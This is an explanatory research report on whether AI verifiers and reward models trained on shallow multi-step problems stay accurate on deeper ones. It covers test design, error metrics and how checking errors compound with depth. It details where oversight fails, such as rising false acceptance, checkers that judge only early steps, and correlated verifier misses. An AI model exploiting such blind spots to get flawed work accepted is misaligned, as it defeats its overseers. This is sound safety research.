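# Whether oversight learned on shallow problems extends to deeper compositional ones

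## What is being asked, and the ideas it rests on

Oversight of AI reasoning means judging whether a model's solution is correct, and using that judgment to accept the solution, rank it against others or reward the model. People can judge short solutions, but longer ones take more work. In *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026) add that human judges may need a model's help to find errors once tasks approach expert difficulty. Developers therefore train a second model to judge solutions, using problems whose solutions people could check. They then use it on problems whose solutions people cannot check.

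This practice assumes that a model trained on shallow solutions will also judge deeper ones accurately. Suppose supervisors have done a good job of labelling solutions of up to four steps, where each step depends on the one before, and the model they train agrees with them on nearly every such solution. That agreement is not yet enough to establish how often the model will be right about a solution of eight steps, or of forty. The greatest depth at which supervisors supplied or confirmed labels is the *checked depth*, and the question is whether the model's judgments stay accurate beyond it.

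### The terms, on a small example

Evaluating (((2+3)×4)−6)×2 from the innermost bracket outwards gives 5, 20, 14 and 28. If a model gets the first two steps right but then writes 20−6=16 and 16×2=32, its last step is correct arithmetic on a wrong value. Because anyone can see this mistake, the example is a convenient stand-in for reasoning with mistakes that nobody can spot.

An *overseer* is any person or model whose judgment decides whether a solution is accepted, how it ranks or what reward it earns. A *reward model* is a trained overseer that scores solutions. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) compared the two usual ways of training one. An *outcome reward model* learns from whether the final answer is right, so the flawed solution is simply labelled "wrong". A *process reward model* learns from a label on each step, and these labels show that the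 error is at 20−6=16. To score a whole solution, Lightman and colleagues multiply together the model's estimated probabilities that each step is correct. A known weakness of outcome labels is that they miss mistakes that cancel out. A solution that writes 20−6=16 and then 16×2=28 contains two mistakes but reaches the right answer, so it passes a check of the final answer.

Either model is often used for *best-of-N*, which means sampling N solutions to the same problem and keeping the one with the highest score. Lightman and colleagues also evaluated their reward models using best-of-N, measuring how often the selected solution had the right final answer.

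A *verifier* gives a verdict of correct or incorrect. *On Learning Verifiers and Implications to Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2025) defines it as taking the problem and the steps written so far, and answering yes if the latest step follows legitimately from what precedes it. *First-error localization* means finding the earliest step at which a solution goes wrong, which can be done by running the verifier on each step in order until it answers no. A *generative verifier* writes out its checking before giving a verdict. A *critique* is a written statement of what is wrong with a solution, or that nothing is wrong. Here it might read "the third step should give 14".

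A verifier can pass a wrong step or solution (*false acceptance*) or fail a right one (*false rejection*). *Verify to Amplify* (Balcan, Blum and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, treats false acceptance as usually the more serious error, because the system then builds on the mistake, whereas after a false rejection it can ask for another attempt.

The right label for 16×2=32 is less obvious. Dziri, Lu and colleagues, whose *Faith and Fate* (2023) studies how language models fail at multi-step problems, would call 20−6=16 a local error (right inputs, wrong calculation) and 16×2=32 a propagation error (right calculation, wrong input). Labelling schemes treat propagation errors differently. Lightman and colleagues stop labelling at the first wrong step. Balcan and colleagues accept any verdict from a verifier on the steps after it. In the data that *AutoPRM* (2024) describes,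 every step after the first significant error counts as incorrect.

| Step as written | Operation | Value | Lightman and colleagues | Balcan and colleagues | *AutoPRM* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2+3=5 | right | right | correct | must accept | correct |
| 5×4=20 | right | right | correct | must accept | correct |
| 20−6=16 | wrong | wrong | incorrect | must reject | incorrect |
| 16×2=32 | right | wrong | no label | either verdict | incorrect |

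The choice matters more as solutions get deeper. If the third step of a forty-step chain is wrong, a verifier trained on *AutoPRM*'s labels has to keep track of that error through the remaining thirty-seven steps, so its task grows with the length of the chain. If the labels stop at the first error, the verifier only has to judge each step on its own.

### Depth, length and number of operations

*Compositional depth* is the largest number of operations in a chain where each needs the result of the one before it. The running example has depth 4, since no step can start until the previous one has finished. Computations with the same number of operations can have different depths. Adding sixteen numbers in pairs, then adding the eight sums in pairs, and so on to a single total takes 8+4+2+1=15 additions, but the longest chain is 4. Adding the same numbers one at a time also takes 15 additions,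 but the depth is 15. Dziri and colleagues use essentially this measure, the longest path through the graph of a computation, and distinguish it from the graph's width.

Length is something else again. Padding the example with three paragraphs of irrelevant story would make it longer and leave its depth at 4.

Published work often uses the word "depth" for one of these other quantities. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) sorts competition mathematics problems by the number of equations and school word problems by the number of calculator steps, both of which count operations. For programming problems it uses the nesting of the code, which is closer to real depth. Tong, Çakar and Pehlevan (2026), in *Boule or Baguette?*, count the distinct states a proof search passes through, including dead ends. That is a reasonable measure of the work involved, but it can be large even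 when the search is not deep.

Depth, text length and the number of operations are hard to separate, even in experiments that try. Al-Negheimish, Ilieva and Kim (2026), in *Probing for Long-Horizon Deductive Reasoning Capabilities in Language Models with Prolog*, gave models sets of facts and if-then rules and asked whether a given statement followed. In their main test, depth and text length had a correlation of 0.97, and length accounted for nearly all of the models' decline in a regression. They then kept the text at about 2,600 tokens by asking questions of different depths about the same set of rules. Average accuracy across four open models still fell, from 85.5% at depth 0 to 68.3% at depth 10. Longer text also lowered accuracy when depth was fixed, since the same models had scored 99.1% at depth 0 when the text was only 133 tokens long. However, a deeper question about the same rules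 also requires using more of them, so this design does not separate depth from the number of operations.

The effect can nearly vanish on simpler problems. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (2026) tested sixteen open-weight models on linear chains with no distractors or contradictions, and found that chain length alone caused no early failure. At 128 steps, one 20-billion-parameter model answered every valid trial correctly, though an 8-billion-parameter model answered only 70% correctly. Both studies are about solving problems, not overseeing solutions, but they suggest that the depth at which a model fails depends heavily on what else the problem requires.

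### Good labels on easy problems, or poor labels on hard ones

Two research programmes study supervision that falls short of the task, and readers often run them together. One takes its name from Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*. At OpenAI they fine-tuned a small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model on those imperfect labels. They scored the result by the share of the performance gap recovered:

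Performance gap recovered is the large model's accuracy gain over the small model when the large model is trained on weak labels, divided by its gain when trained on true labels.

A score of 0 means the student only matched its teacher, and 1 means the teacher's errors did not reduce the student's performance. With GPT-4 as the student and a teacher at the level of GPT-2, the score on language tasks was typically about one half. It was much lower for reward modelling, the task closest to oversight.

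*Easy-to-hard generalization* is good performance on hard problems after reliable supervision on easy ones only. Burns and colleagues discuss it in an appendix, and Sun, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Easy-to-Hard Generalization*, made it the focus of their work on reward models for competition mathematics. In the running example, a weak-to-strong supervisor labels chains of depth 12 and gets some of them wrong, while an easy-to-hard supervisor labels only chains up to depth 4 and gets them all right.

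The two set-ups can fail in different ways. A student model trained on noisy labels may learn to copy its teacher's mistakes, and the theoretical analysis in *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) accordingly traces the main limits to the weak model and the training objective. When the labels are reliable but cover only easy problems, the student has no mistakes to copy but also no labels for the hard problems. Burns and colleagues describe this as covariate shift, meaning that the inputs change between training and use but the right answer for each input stays the same. They found that the problem was not trivial even with perfect labels, and were unsure which set-up would matter more for future systems.

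An overseer working on problems deeper than those it has been checked on must generalize from easy to hard, where "hard" means only "deeper". A competition problem can instead be hard because it needs an obscure theorem, and success or failure on it is then weak evidence about the ability to handle depth.

### Two strategies for work that people cannot check

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), written mostly at the UK's AI Security Institute, describes two general strategies for supervising AI in the region without labels. One is to train on tasks that people can check and trust the skill to generalize. The other is to divide the task into parts that people can check, as proposals such as debate and amplification do. The paper focuses on the use of AI agents for safety research, which includes many of what Bowkis and colleagues call hard-to-supervise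 fuzzy tasks, which have no clear criteria for success and on which human judgment is systematically flawed.

They have several doubts about trusting generalization. The checkable task is a proxy, and training on it can be no better than the evaluations behind it. In their example, an agent learns to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it will later design experiments that reveal whether a model is honest. If the existing tests measure honesty badly, learning to predict their results may be of little use. More basically, nobody can measure generalization to a task without some way of judging performance on that task. They are also not reassured that models already do well at some fuzzy tasks, such as writing, because people can judge writing reliably enough to train models on it directly.

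They see two ways forward: a theory of generalization good enough to predict the result in advance, or better ways to evaluate the real task. Better evaluation leads back to dividing the task up, and they have reservations about that too. Some of the parts will still require difficult judgment, and existing methods don't include a way to recombine uncertain findings that share assumptions.

Only part of this applies to arithmetic, because the criteria for a correct sum are clear. The difficulty about measurement does apply to a supervisor who cannot label anything past depth 4. But a researcher can compute the answer to a forty-step chain with a program, hide it from the overseer during training, and use it for the test. This makes exact problems useful for studying depth, but good results on them would not settle the harder case, where researchers have no such answers. Bowkis and colleagues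 worry less about the ordinary shift between training and deployment, because developers can keep training on data from deployment. That remedy requires correct feedback on the new data, which supervisors cannot give beyond the depth they can check.

### Why checking might carry over, and why it might not

The optimistic case starts from the fact that checking a solution is often easier than finding one. Finding a route that visits every point of a large network once and returns to its start (a Hamiltonian cycle) can be extremely hard, but confirming that a proposed route does so takes one pass along it. *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (2025) argues theoretically, with this task as a test case, that a reward model can learn to score correct responses above incorrect ones without learning to produce them. An overseer might therefore be reliable on problems too deep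 for it to solve.

More to the point, the rule for checking a step does not change with depth. Whether 14×2=28 comes fourth or fortieth, the check is the same. Balcan and colleagues build this into both of their papers as the assumption that each step can be judged locally, given the problem and the steps before it. If that holds, a forty-step solution is forty small checks of a kind that supervisors have already labelled. The 2025 paper also shows that the labelling need not become ruinous. To learn a verifier with error rate at most ε, with probability at least 1−δ, it is enough to have a number of labelled solutions of the order of

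(1/ε) × (d × log T + log(1/δ)),

where d measures how rich the class of possible verifiers is and T is the maximum number of steps in a solution. Because T enters only through its logarithm, going from 10 steps to 20 adds no more to the bill than going from 20 to 40.

Pessimists accept that a rule independent of depth exists, but deny that shallow labels are enough to identify it. A verifier that checks every step properly and one that checks only the first four properly, then accepts whatever follows, give identical verdicts on solutions of up to four steps. No number of additional labels at that depth would distinguish them, so which one training produces depends on the model and the training method.

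The theorem does not help here either, because its guarantee covers only solutions drawn from the same distribution as the labelled ones. The number of labels needed grows slowly with the solution length T, but some of the labels have to come from solutions of that length. Balcan and colleagues also define a stronger kind of verifier, whose guarantee still holds when solutions are written differently, but not when the problems themselves change, as they do when moving to deeper ones.

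Experiments on solving problems show that this happens in practice. Dziri and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on multiplication and other multi-step tasks until it was nearly perfect on problems like those it had seen. It failed on wider and deeper ones, even after training on fully written-out steps. Tong and colleagues found a related weakness in newer models, on a task closer to oversight because the model has to judge whether a logical statement is true or false. They trained models on statements with short proofs and tested them on statements with longer proofs. On the deepest family of statements, models trained to write out a proof first did up to 50 percentage points worse than models trained to answer immediately.

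A correct verdict can hide a failure in the reasoning behind it. At depth 22 in a test by Al-Negheimish and colleagues, GPT-5.5, the best of the eight models, correctly ruled 84 statements unprovable, but its reasoning summaries identified the missing fact for only 34 of them.

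## How to build a test in which only depth changes

A program can generate and label chains of any depth, so an experimenter can measure directly whether an overseer stays accurate beyond the depth to which it was checked. The operations also stay the same as depth increases, so a forty-step chain of additions and multiplications has the same kinds of steps as a four-step chain.

### The experiment, step by step

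Suppose the problems are arithmetic chains and the checked depth is 4.

1. Choose a few primitive operations, such as adding, subtracting and multiplying small whole numbers, and confirm that the overseer can judge each one on its own. Otherwise a failure on deep chains might only be a failure at multiplication.
2. Generate the same number of problems at every depth from 1 to 16.
3. Write right and wrong solutions to each problem. For a wrong one, change a single step and recompute everything after it from the wrong value.
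4. Train an overseer on labelled solutions of depths 1 to 4.
5. Test it on new problems at those depths, then at depth 5, 6 and so on, and report each depth separately.
6. Train a second overseer of the same kind on the same number of solutions, drawn from all sixteen depths, and give it the same test.

In *Compositional Generalization with Tree Stack Memory Units*, Arabshahi, Lu and colleagues (2019) used much of this template to test how well models judge whether equations are true. They trained the models on equations of depths 1 to 7 and tested them on depths up to 19, with about 10,000 equations at most depths.

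Writing the wrong solutions takes the most care. For logic puzzles, Chi and Wang (2026), in *Verifiable Counterfactual Supervision for Process Reward Models*, start from a correct chain of deductions and corrupt one step. For most types of error, a symbolic prover (a program that checks whether a statement follows from given rules) then confirms that the corrupted conclusion does not follow from the earlier steps. The prover also recomputes the later steps. They then put both versions into English with the same names and background story, so the two differ mainly in their reasoning.

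The labels should come from checking each solution's steps. Comparing a solution with a single reference solution is risky because the number of valid routes grows with depth, as *TIER* (2026) points out for chains of software tool calls. An overseer that accepted correct but unusual routes would be wrongly marked as mistaken more often as depth increased.

Deep problems may be hard to judge even with practice, so comparing an overseer trained only on shallow problems with one trained at all depths shows how much of any decline comes from the lack of deep training examples. Hupkes, Dankers and colleagues (2019), in *Compositionality decomposed*, made this comparison for models applying nested text-editing functions such as "reverse" and "repeat". Removing long sequences from the training data made a transformer (the architecture behind current language models) less accurate at every number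 of functions they examined. Two older architectures scored about the same at a given number of functions with or without long sequences in training, so missing examples explain little of their failure.

### Deeper problems and new combinations

Hupkes and colleagues also separate two abilities that a deep problem can require. *Productivity* is the ability to handle sequences longer than any in training or, in this report, deeper ones. *Systematicity* is the ability to handle new combinations of familiar parts, as when someone who understands "brown dog" and "black cat" also understands "brown cat". To test systematicity, they removed four pairs of adjacent functions from the training data but kept each function in other contexts. The transformer was correct on 72% of the sequences containing those pairs, well below its overall accuracy.

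A deeper chain contains more pairs of neighbouring operations, so it is more likely to include a pair absent from training. If an overseer fails at depth 8, the cause may be an unfamiliar pair rather than the depth itself. The designer can rule this out by building the deep problems only from pairs in the training data and testing new pairs separately at depths up to 4.

The productivity test in *Compositionality decomposed* does not isolate depth, because Hupkes and colleagues split their data by the number of functions. Between the training and test sets, the average number of functions rose from 4.3 to 11.5, the average length from 16.3 to 32.9 tokens, and the average depth from 3.9 to 8.2. Any of these increases could explain the lower test scores.

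### What else changes with depth

A chain may be less deep than it looks because fewer steps can give the same result. Adding 3 and then 4 is the same as adding 7, and multiplying by zero makes every earlier step irrelevant. Ma and Anand (2026), in *Irreducible Supervision Enables Compositional Generalization in Post-Training*, studied this in a language for transforming grids of coloured cells, where mirroring a grid vertically and then horizontally is the same as rotating it by 180 degrees. They trained a model to write a program from three examples of its input and output. The model solved 18.3% of new two-step problems within 64 attempts when it was trained on 100 two-step programs that no single operation could replace, with examples chosen to rule out one-step explanations. It solved 6.9% when the examples were chosen carelessly, and at most 1% when a single operation could replace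 the programs. Chains that can be shortened therefore teach a model very little about depth, and in a test they would make an overseer look better than it is. *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026) removed a related shortcut, where a model can get the answer from whether some count is odd or even. Without it, a small model trained to judge relations at depths 2 to 5 did little better than guessing by depth 9.

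Token length is harder to separate from depth. *LUCID* (2026) reports that GPT-5-mini, as a judge, underrated steps of up to 200 characters by 7 to 10 percentage points and longer steps by about 30. Longer steps may also be more complicated, but in a controlled experiment described in *CoLD* (2025), length affected process reward models' scores even when it was separated from the quality of the reasoning. A test can control for length by wording every step the same way and padding the shallow problems to the length of the deep ones. Asking questions of different depths about one fixed text, as Al-Negheimish and colleagues did, also controls for length.

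Neither remedy equalizes the number of operations. That requires problems with different shapes. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) uses Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With four numbers, every solution takes three operations, but (a+b)×(c−d) has depth 2 and ((a+b)×c)−d has depth 3. When the last operation was a division, the smallest model's solutions were right 88% of the time with two numbers on each side of the division sign, 77% with three numbers before it, and 61% with three after it. The last two shapes have the same depth, so depth is not the only thing about shape that matters. Park and colleagues suggest that the model struggles to commit to an operation before working out what follows it, which may be less of a problem for an overseer reading a finished solution.

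The mix of operations can also change with depth. Generators often discard problems whose answers fall outside a range such as 1 to 99, and Park and colleagues calculate that this makes each multiplication or division about a tenth as likely to appear as an addition or subtraction. Since a long chain has more chances to leave the range, the filter could make deep problems easier per step than shallow ones. Park and colleagues avoid this bias by choosing the pattern of operations first and then finding numbers that fit.

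Half the solutions at each depth should be right, so that an overseer cannot do well by always giving the same verdict. Even then, some visible feature may predict the answer. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, trained BERT, an early language model, to judge whether a statement follows from a set of facts and rules. A statement is more likely to be provable when there are more rules, and in their data 93% of statements with 80 rules were provable. At depth 6 the model scored 95.5% on problems from the generator used in training, but 57.3% on problems from another generator covering the same range. Balancing the labels for most rule counts raised the 57.3% to 68.1%. Balancing them for three features at once would have required generating at least 56 times as much data as they kept.

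Matched pairs avoid much of that drawback. If every problem comes with one right and one wrong solution, nothing in the problem can predict the label, although features of the solution still can. In one of Chi and Wang's examples, the flawed solution skips a necessary deduction, so it has six steps while the correct one has seven. An overseer could learn to tell them apart by counting steps rather than checking the reasoning.

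The position of the error matters because errors in a deep solution can occur at later steps than a shallow solution has. A verifier that checks only the first four steps would catch every error at step 3 of an eight-step solution but none at step 7. If most errors in the test came early, the verifier would look reliable. The designer should therefore vary the position of the error separately from the depth of the solution, and report both. The effect of position also depends on the task. *MPBench* (2025), a benchmark of reasoning about text and images, found that models got worse at searching for a correct line of reasoning when errors came later, while their judgments of individual steps were less sensitive to position and sometimes improved.

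Wrong solutions also differ in how convincing they are. In *Variation in Verification*, Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong mathematics solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B, but only 17% of those written by the stronger Qwen3-32B. A program can hold this constant by inserting the same kinds of error in the same proportions at every depth. Chi and Wang use eleven kinds, but acknowledge that these may not cover the mistakes language models make, so a second test with errors written by models is worth running.

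The second test has another problem: the model writing the solutions also gets worse with depth. Its mistakes may become cruder and easier to spot, which would hide a decline in the overseer. Right solutions also become scarce. Zhou and colleagues sampled four right and four wrong solutions per problem where they could, but very hard problems yielded fewer than four right ones. Filling the gap with right solutions written by a program would let the overseer learn to tell the two writing styles apart. At least in the main test, the same program should write both the right and the wrong solutions.

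### Choosing what to measure

Accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing what guessing would score. If 90% of the solutions at some depth are wrong, an overseer that rejects everything is 90% accurate. *SanSi* (2026) reports results on a logic puzzle where chance is 50%. Qwen3.5-4B scored 74.3% at the depths it had trained on and 50.0% at greater depths. Longer training raised accuracy to 80.5% at the trained depths but only to 51.5% at the greater ones, so progress at trained depths did not predict progress beyond them. Averaging over all depths would have hidden this difference.

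Even accuracy well above chance can hide a change in the kind of error. Imagine an overseer that becomes more lenient as solutions get deeper, tested on 100 right and 100 wrong solutions at each depth:

| Depth | Right solutions rejected | Wrong solutions accepted | Accuracy | Accepted solutions that are wrong | The same, if one solution in ten is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 18 | 2 | 90% | 2% | 18% |
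| 8 | 10 | 10 | 90% | 10% | 50% |
| 16 | 2 | 18 | 90% | 16% | 62% |

Accuracy stays at 90% while false acceptance rises ninefold. The last column applies the same error rates to a generator that rarely succeeds, as generators might on deep problems. In that column, most solutions the overseer accepts are wrong by depth 16. Experimenters should therefore report false acceptance and false rejection separately, along with the share of correct solutions in the test.

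First-error localization is a stricter measure. Chi and Wang gave several models 100 solutions of seven to ten steps. Gemini 3.1 classified 94% of the steps correctly but found the first error only 83% of the time, and for Kimi K2.5 the figures were 63% and 10%. Some studies use this stricter standard in their headline numbers. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) gives a verifier credit on a wrong solution only if it names the right step, so a low score may mean that the verifier rejected wrong solutions but named the wrong step, not that it accepted them. *The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* (2026) describes how a mistaken step can look plausible until its consequences appear in a later step, which the verifier then marks as the error. A random guess is also less likely to find the first error in a longer solution, with a chance of one in four for four steps and one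 in sixteen for sixteen.

The natural measure for a reward model is ranking quality, which is how often it scores a right solution above a wrong one to the same problem. Ranking can stay accurate even when accept-or-reject decisions based on the scores do not. Suppose right and wrong solutions score 0.9 and 0.3 at depth 4, but 0.4 and 0.2 at depth 16. The ranking is perfect at both depths, but a rule that accepts anything above 0.5 rejects every solution at depth 16.

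Best-of-N comes closest to how developers use reward models, but its scores also depend on the generator. When Chi and Wang used their reward model to choose among eight solutions written by Qwen-2.5-7B, it picked a correct one 61.5% of the time on average. A perfect overseer would have scored 80%, because some sets of eight contained no correct solution. That ceiling is likely to fall with depth, so best-of-N scores could fall even if the overseer does not get worse.

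### Composing problems automatically

Hand-written arithmetic is a narrow basis for conclusions about depth. Xiang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Environments Are LEGO Bricks*, describe RACES, a system that builds deep problems from more varied parts. Each part is an "environment", which has a generator of inputs, code that computes the one correct output, a description in words and a program that checks answers. RACES can join two environments if the output of one is the right type of input for the other, and it can add more in the same way. The set has 300 environments and includes only those that Claude Sonnet 4.5 could solve more than 95% of the time, which helps ensure that failures on chains reflect depth. RACES also discards a chain if a step fails to run, repeats an earlier value, or produces 0, 1 or an integer above 500. These filters remove some trivial chains, but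 they do not check whether a shorter chain would compute the same thing.

Two of its formats suit a depth test well. In the sequential format, the model must give every intermediate result of a chain, and in the parallel format, it must solve several unrelated problems in one prompt. Eight environments in sequence and eight in parallel involve similar amounts of text and work, but the chain is eight environments deep and the parallel set only one. Comparing them would largely separate the effect of depth from that of the number of operations. However, counting environments is a coarse measure of depth, because a single environment may take up to 400 elementary steps.

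Xiang and colleagues used RACES to train problem solvers rather than overseers. They treat the number of environments in a chain as a way to control difficulty, and they found that a 4-billion-parameter model earned lower rewards in training as chains grew from 2 environments to 6. But the reward is the fraction of the chain completed before the first mistake, which falls with length even if every step is equally easy. A model that got each step right 90% of the time would average 0.86 on chains of two and 0.70 on chains of six. They also recommend training on chains of moderate size, because the model's average score on outside benchmarks rose from 50.8 at size 2 to 51.2 at size 5, then dropped to 50.7 at size 6, but differences that small could easily be noise.

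### Whether synthetic depth resembles real depth

The main objection to this approach is that research and software may be deep in a different way from synthetic problems. The steps of a research argument are not numbered, the operations change from one step to the next, and people can disagree about whether a step is valid. A bug may come from an assumption shared by twenty parts of a program, with no single first error. There is some evidence that skill on synthetic problems transfers poorly. Training on 20,000 of Chi and Wang's logic examples raised a model's score on ProcessBench, a test of finding errors in written mathematics, from 4.1 to only 19.2 out of 100.

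Hupkes and colleagues defend artificial data by arguing that results from natural data are hard to interpret. A model may fail on natural text because training on that text did too little to make it learn the underlying rules, or succeed through memory and rough heuristics. A clean problem with exact labels and familiar operations rules out most explanations that would excuse a failure. If an overseer can check four additions but not eight, its developers have little reason to trust it with a long proof just because it did well on short ones.

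That reply has limits, because real problems can also be easier. They offer cross-checks that a bare chain lacks, and a model's training has often covered the subject already. The two kinds have given very different results when models are trained to solve problems. In Ma and Anand's grid language, which their model could not use at all before training, training on 250 two-step examples led to a success rate of only 2.2% on three-step problems. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined existing problems with checkable answers into chains of two, and training on them raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy on chains of three from 40% to 69%. Joining realistic problems this way keeps the answers exact and makes the operations more like those an overseer would meet in practice.

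## How small checking errors add up with depth

An overseer's verdicts can get worse with depth even if it judges the fortieth step as accurately as the fourth. A verifier that accepts a solution only when it accepts every step has more chances to make a mistake as the solution gets longer. Knowing how much accuracy would fall with a constant error rate per step helps in interpreting a falling accuracy curve.

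### Many step verdicts, one overall verdict

Suppose a verifier wrongly rejects a correct step with probability a, and its mistakes on different steps are independent. A correct solution of n steps then passes with probability

(1−a)^n.

A supervisor who measures a pass rate of 0.96 at four steps would estimate a=0.01 and should expect a pass rate of about 0.37 at a hundred steps. Only a lower figure would suggest that the verifier has become worse at judging individual steps. This prediction is sensitive to small errors in estimating a. If the true value is 0.02, the pass rate is still 0.92 at four steps but only 0.13 at a hundred.

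The verifier can also accept wrong steps. Let q be the probability that the solver gets a step wrong, and b the probability that the verifier misses a wrong step. A step can get through by being right and accepted, with probability (1−q)(1−a), or by being wrong and accepted, with probability qb. An accepted solution is sound only if every step got through the first way, so the chance that it is sound is

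[(1−q)(1−a) / ((1−q)(1−a) + qb)]^n.

The table uses q=0.02, a=0.01 and b=0.1 at every depth.

| Steps | Solutions sound before checking | Solutions accepted | Flawed solutions accepted | Accepted solutions that are sound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 90% | 87% | 9.3% | 99% |
| 50 | 36% | 24% | 3.8% | 90% |
| 200 | 1.8% | 0.36% | 0.12% | 66% |

The verifier is still very useful at 200 steps, where 1.8% of all solutions are sound, compared with 66% of those it accepts. It accepts a smaller share of flawed solutions than it does at shorter lengths, because a long flawed solution usually contains several errors and the verifier has to catch only one. But a solution it accepts is less likely to be sound than a shorter one, because the solver hardly ever writes a sound solution of that length.

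A test with inserted errors can miss this decline. Suppose half the test solutions are right and the other half contain exactly one wrong step, with everything after it calculated correctly from the wrong value. Right solutions pass with probability (1−a)^n and flawed ones with probability b(1−a)^(n−1). The ratio is (1−a)/b = 9.9 at any depth, so about 91% of accepted solutions are right whether they have 5 steps or 200. The test would show false rejections rising with depth, but not that accepted solutions become less trustworthy as a solver makes more mistakes.

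*Odds Law* (Aksu, 2026) proves that acceptance by a single check multiplies the odds that something is right by the same ratio, (1−a)/b. Here, acceptance raises the odds that a step is right from 49:1 to about 485:1. Halving b therefore raises the 66% in the table to 81%, while halving a leaves it at 66%. But halving a nearly triples the share of sound 200-step solutions that pass, from 13% to 37%.

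Some systems try to repair the steps they reject, which adds another source of error. *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, a 2026 analysis of a business software agent, states that repair helps only if a step is more likely to be wrong, caught and fixed than to be right, flagged and broken. Suppose the checker catches 90% of errors and flags 1% of correct steps, and that half of the repairs to wrong steps succeed and half of the repairs to correct steps break them. If the solver gets each step right 98% of the time, repair raises the chance of getting 100 steps all right from 13% to 20%. If the solver gets each step right 99.5% of the time, repair lowers that chance from 61% to 46%, because there are fewer errors to fix and about as many correct steps to break.

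### Trees of judgments

Branching makes the number of judgments grow much faster than depth. If a question splits into three parts, and every part splits into three again for a total of four rounds, there are 1+3+9+27+81=121 judgments to make, although no chain contains more than five. If each judgment is independently right 99% of the time, the probability that all 121 are right is about 0.30.

| Rounds of splitting | Judgments | All right at 99% each | Error rate allowed per judgment for a 90% chance that all are right |
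|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 13 | 88% | 1 in 124 |
| 4 | 121 | 30% | 1 in 1,150 |
| 6 | 1,093 | 0.002% | 1 in 10,400 |

The allowed error rate per judgment is roughly the acceptable chance of overall failure divided by the number of judgments. Each further round of splitting into three therefore cuts the allowed rate to about a third, whereas adding one step to a long chain changes it very little.

This arithmetic assumes that one wrong judgment spoils the result. If the three branches are instead separate attempts at the same question, each right 99% of the time, and the parent takes the majority answer, the parent is right 99.97% of the time. John von Neumann used duplication in a similar way in the 1950s to show that a circuit can compute reliably with unreliable parts, provided the parts fail rarely enough. But branches that repeat the same question do not divide the work into smaller pieces,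 so a system that does both needs extra branches for the repetition.

### When mistakes are not independent

If errors are not independent, the formulas above can be far off in either direction. Aksu gives bounds that hold for any pattern of errors. If each of 50 stages is right 99% of the time and any single error makes the final result wrong, the final result is right between 50% and 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, it is right about 61% of the time.

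Multiplying per-step pass rates can underestimate how many correct solutions pass when a verifier's mistakes cluster in certain problems. Suppose one verifier rejects 1% of correct steps in every problem, while another rejects none in half of all problems and 2% in the other half. Both average 1%, and both pass about 96% of correct four-step solutions. At a hundred steps, the first passes 37% of correct solutions and the second passes 57%. The two would be hard to distinguish from measurements at depth 4.

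Clustering is more of a problem when a system relies on repeated checks. *Winning Gold at IMO 2025 with a Model-Agnostic Verification-and-Refinement Pipeline* (2025) describes a system for olympiad mathematics that accepts a solution only if it passes the same verifier five times. If one run misses 10% of flawed solutions and the runs are independent, all five miss only 1 in 100,000. But if half of those misses come from a kind of flaw that the verifier never detects, 5% of flawed solutions pass however many times it runs. Extra runs also reject more correct solutions. A verifier that wrongly rejects 5% of them in one run rejects 23% over five independent runs.

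Votes on individual steps have the same strength and the same weakness. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, had a language model solve the Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves. They sampled answers for each move until one answer led every other by k votes. If a single answer is right with probability p and has only one wrong rival, the chance of getting all s moves right is

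(1 + ((1−p)/p)^k)^(−s).

With a 1% error rate, a lead of three votes gives a 34% chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four gives 99%. The necessary lead grows only with the logarithm of the number of moves, so removing independent errors takes few extra votes per move, even in a very long chain. Meyerson and colleagues used a model with an error rate below 1%. It needed a lead of three and completed the puzzle without a mistake. They also discarded answers that were too long or badly formatted. Without that filter, more moves got two wrong votes in a row than would be expected if errors were independent.

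This kind of voting fails on a different puzzle, Checkers Jumping, in which two rows of pieces have to swap places by sliding and jumping. Pushkin and Abbé (2026), in *LEAD*, gave models the winning strategy and asked for one move at a time. Errors were very rare on most moves, but OpenAI's o4-mini was wrong more than half the time on a few of them, and there more votes only confirmed the wrong move. With twelve pieces a side, which takes 168 moves, voting succeeded in 16% of runs. The hard moves mostly differed between models, which is a reason to choose a second overseer from another model family rather than run the first one again.

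Pushkin and Abbé tested their remedy on solving, but it also matters for checking. When votes disagreed, they had the model write out the next eight moves instead of one, so that a bad move could cause a visible problem while there was still time to change it. Success with twelve pieces a side rose from 16% to 56%. A verifier can benefit in the same way if it rejects a solution when a later step exposes an earlier mistake. Suppose each later step has a 5% chance of exposing any given error. With the values of q, a and b used earlier, the share of accepted solutions that are sound then levels off at about 96%, instead of falling to 66% at 200 steps. It levels off because later steps have many chances to expose early errors, though the verifier is still likely to miss errors near the end.

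How much this helps depends on the subject. In a bare arithmetic chain, the error 20−6=16 can be followed by 16×2=32 without ever producing a contradiction. In science and software, later work tests earlier work. Ben-Eliezer, Mikulincer and colleagues (2022) modelled this in *Is This Correct?* as a growing tree of claims, each building on an older one. A claim is false if it contains an error of its own or rests on a false claim. Each new claim triggers, with some probability, a check of its ancestors up to a fixed number of levels back. They proved that sufficiently frequent and deep checks eventually eliminate the effects of every error, while rare or shallow checks can let an error spread forever. No check has to reach the root, because people keep building on influential claims and so keep checking them. *Errors are Robustly Tamed in Cumulative Knowledge Processes* (2023) extends the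 analysis to claims that rest on several others.

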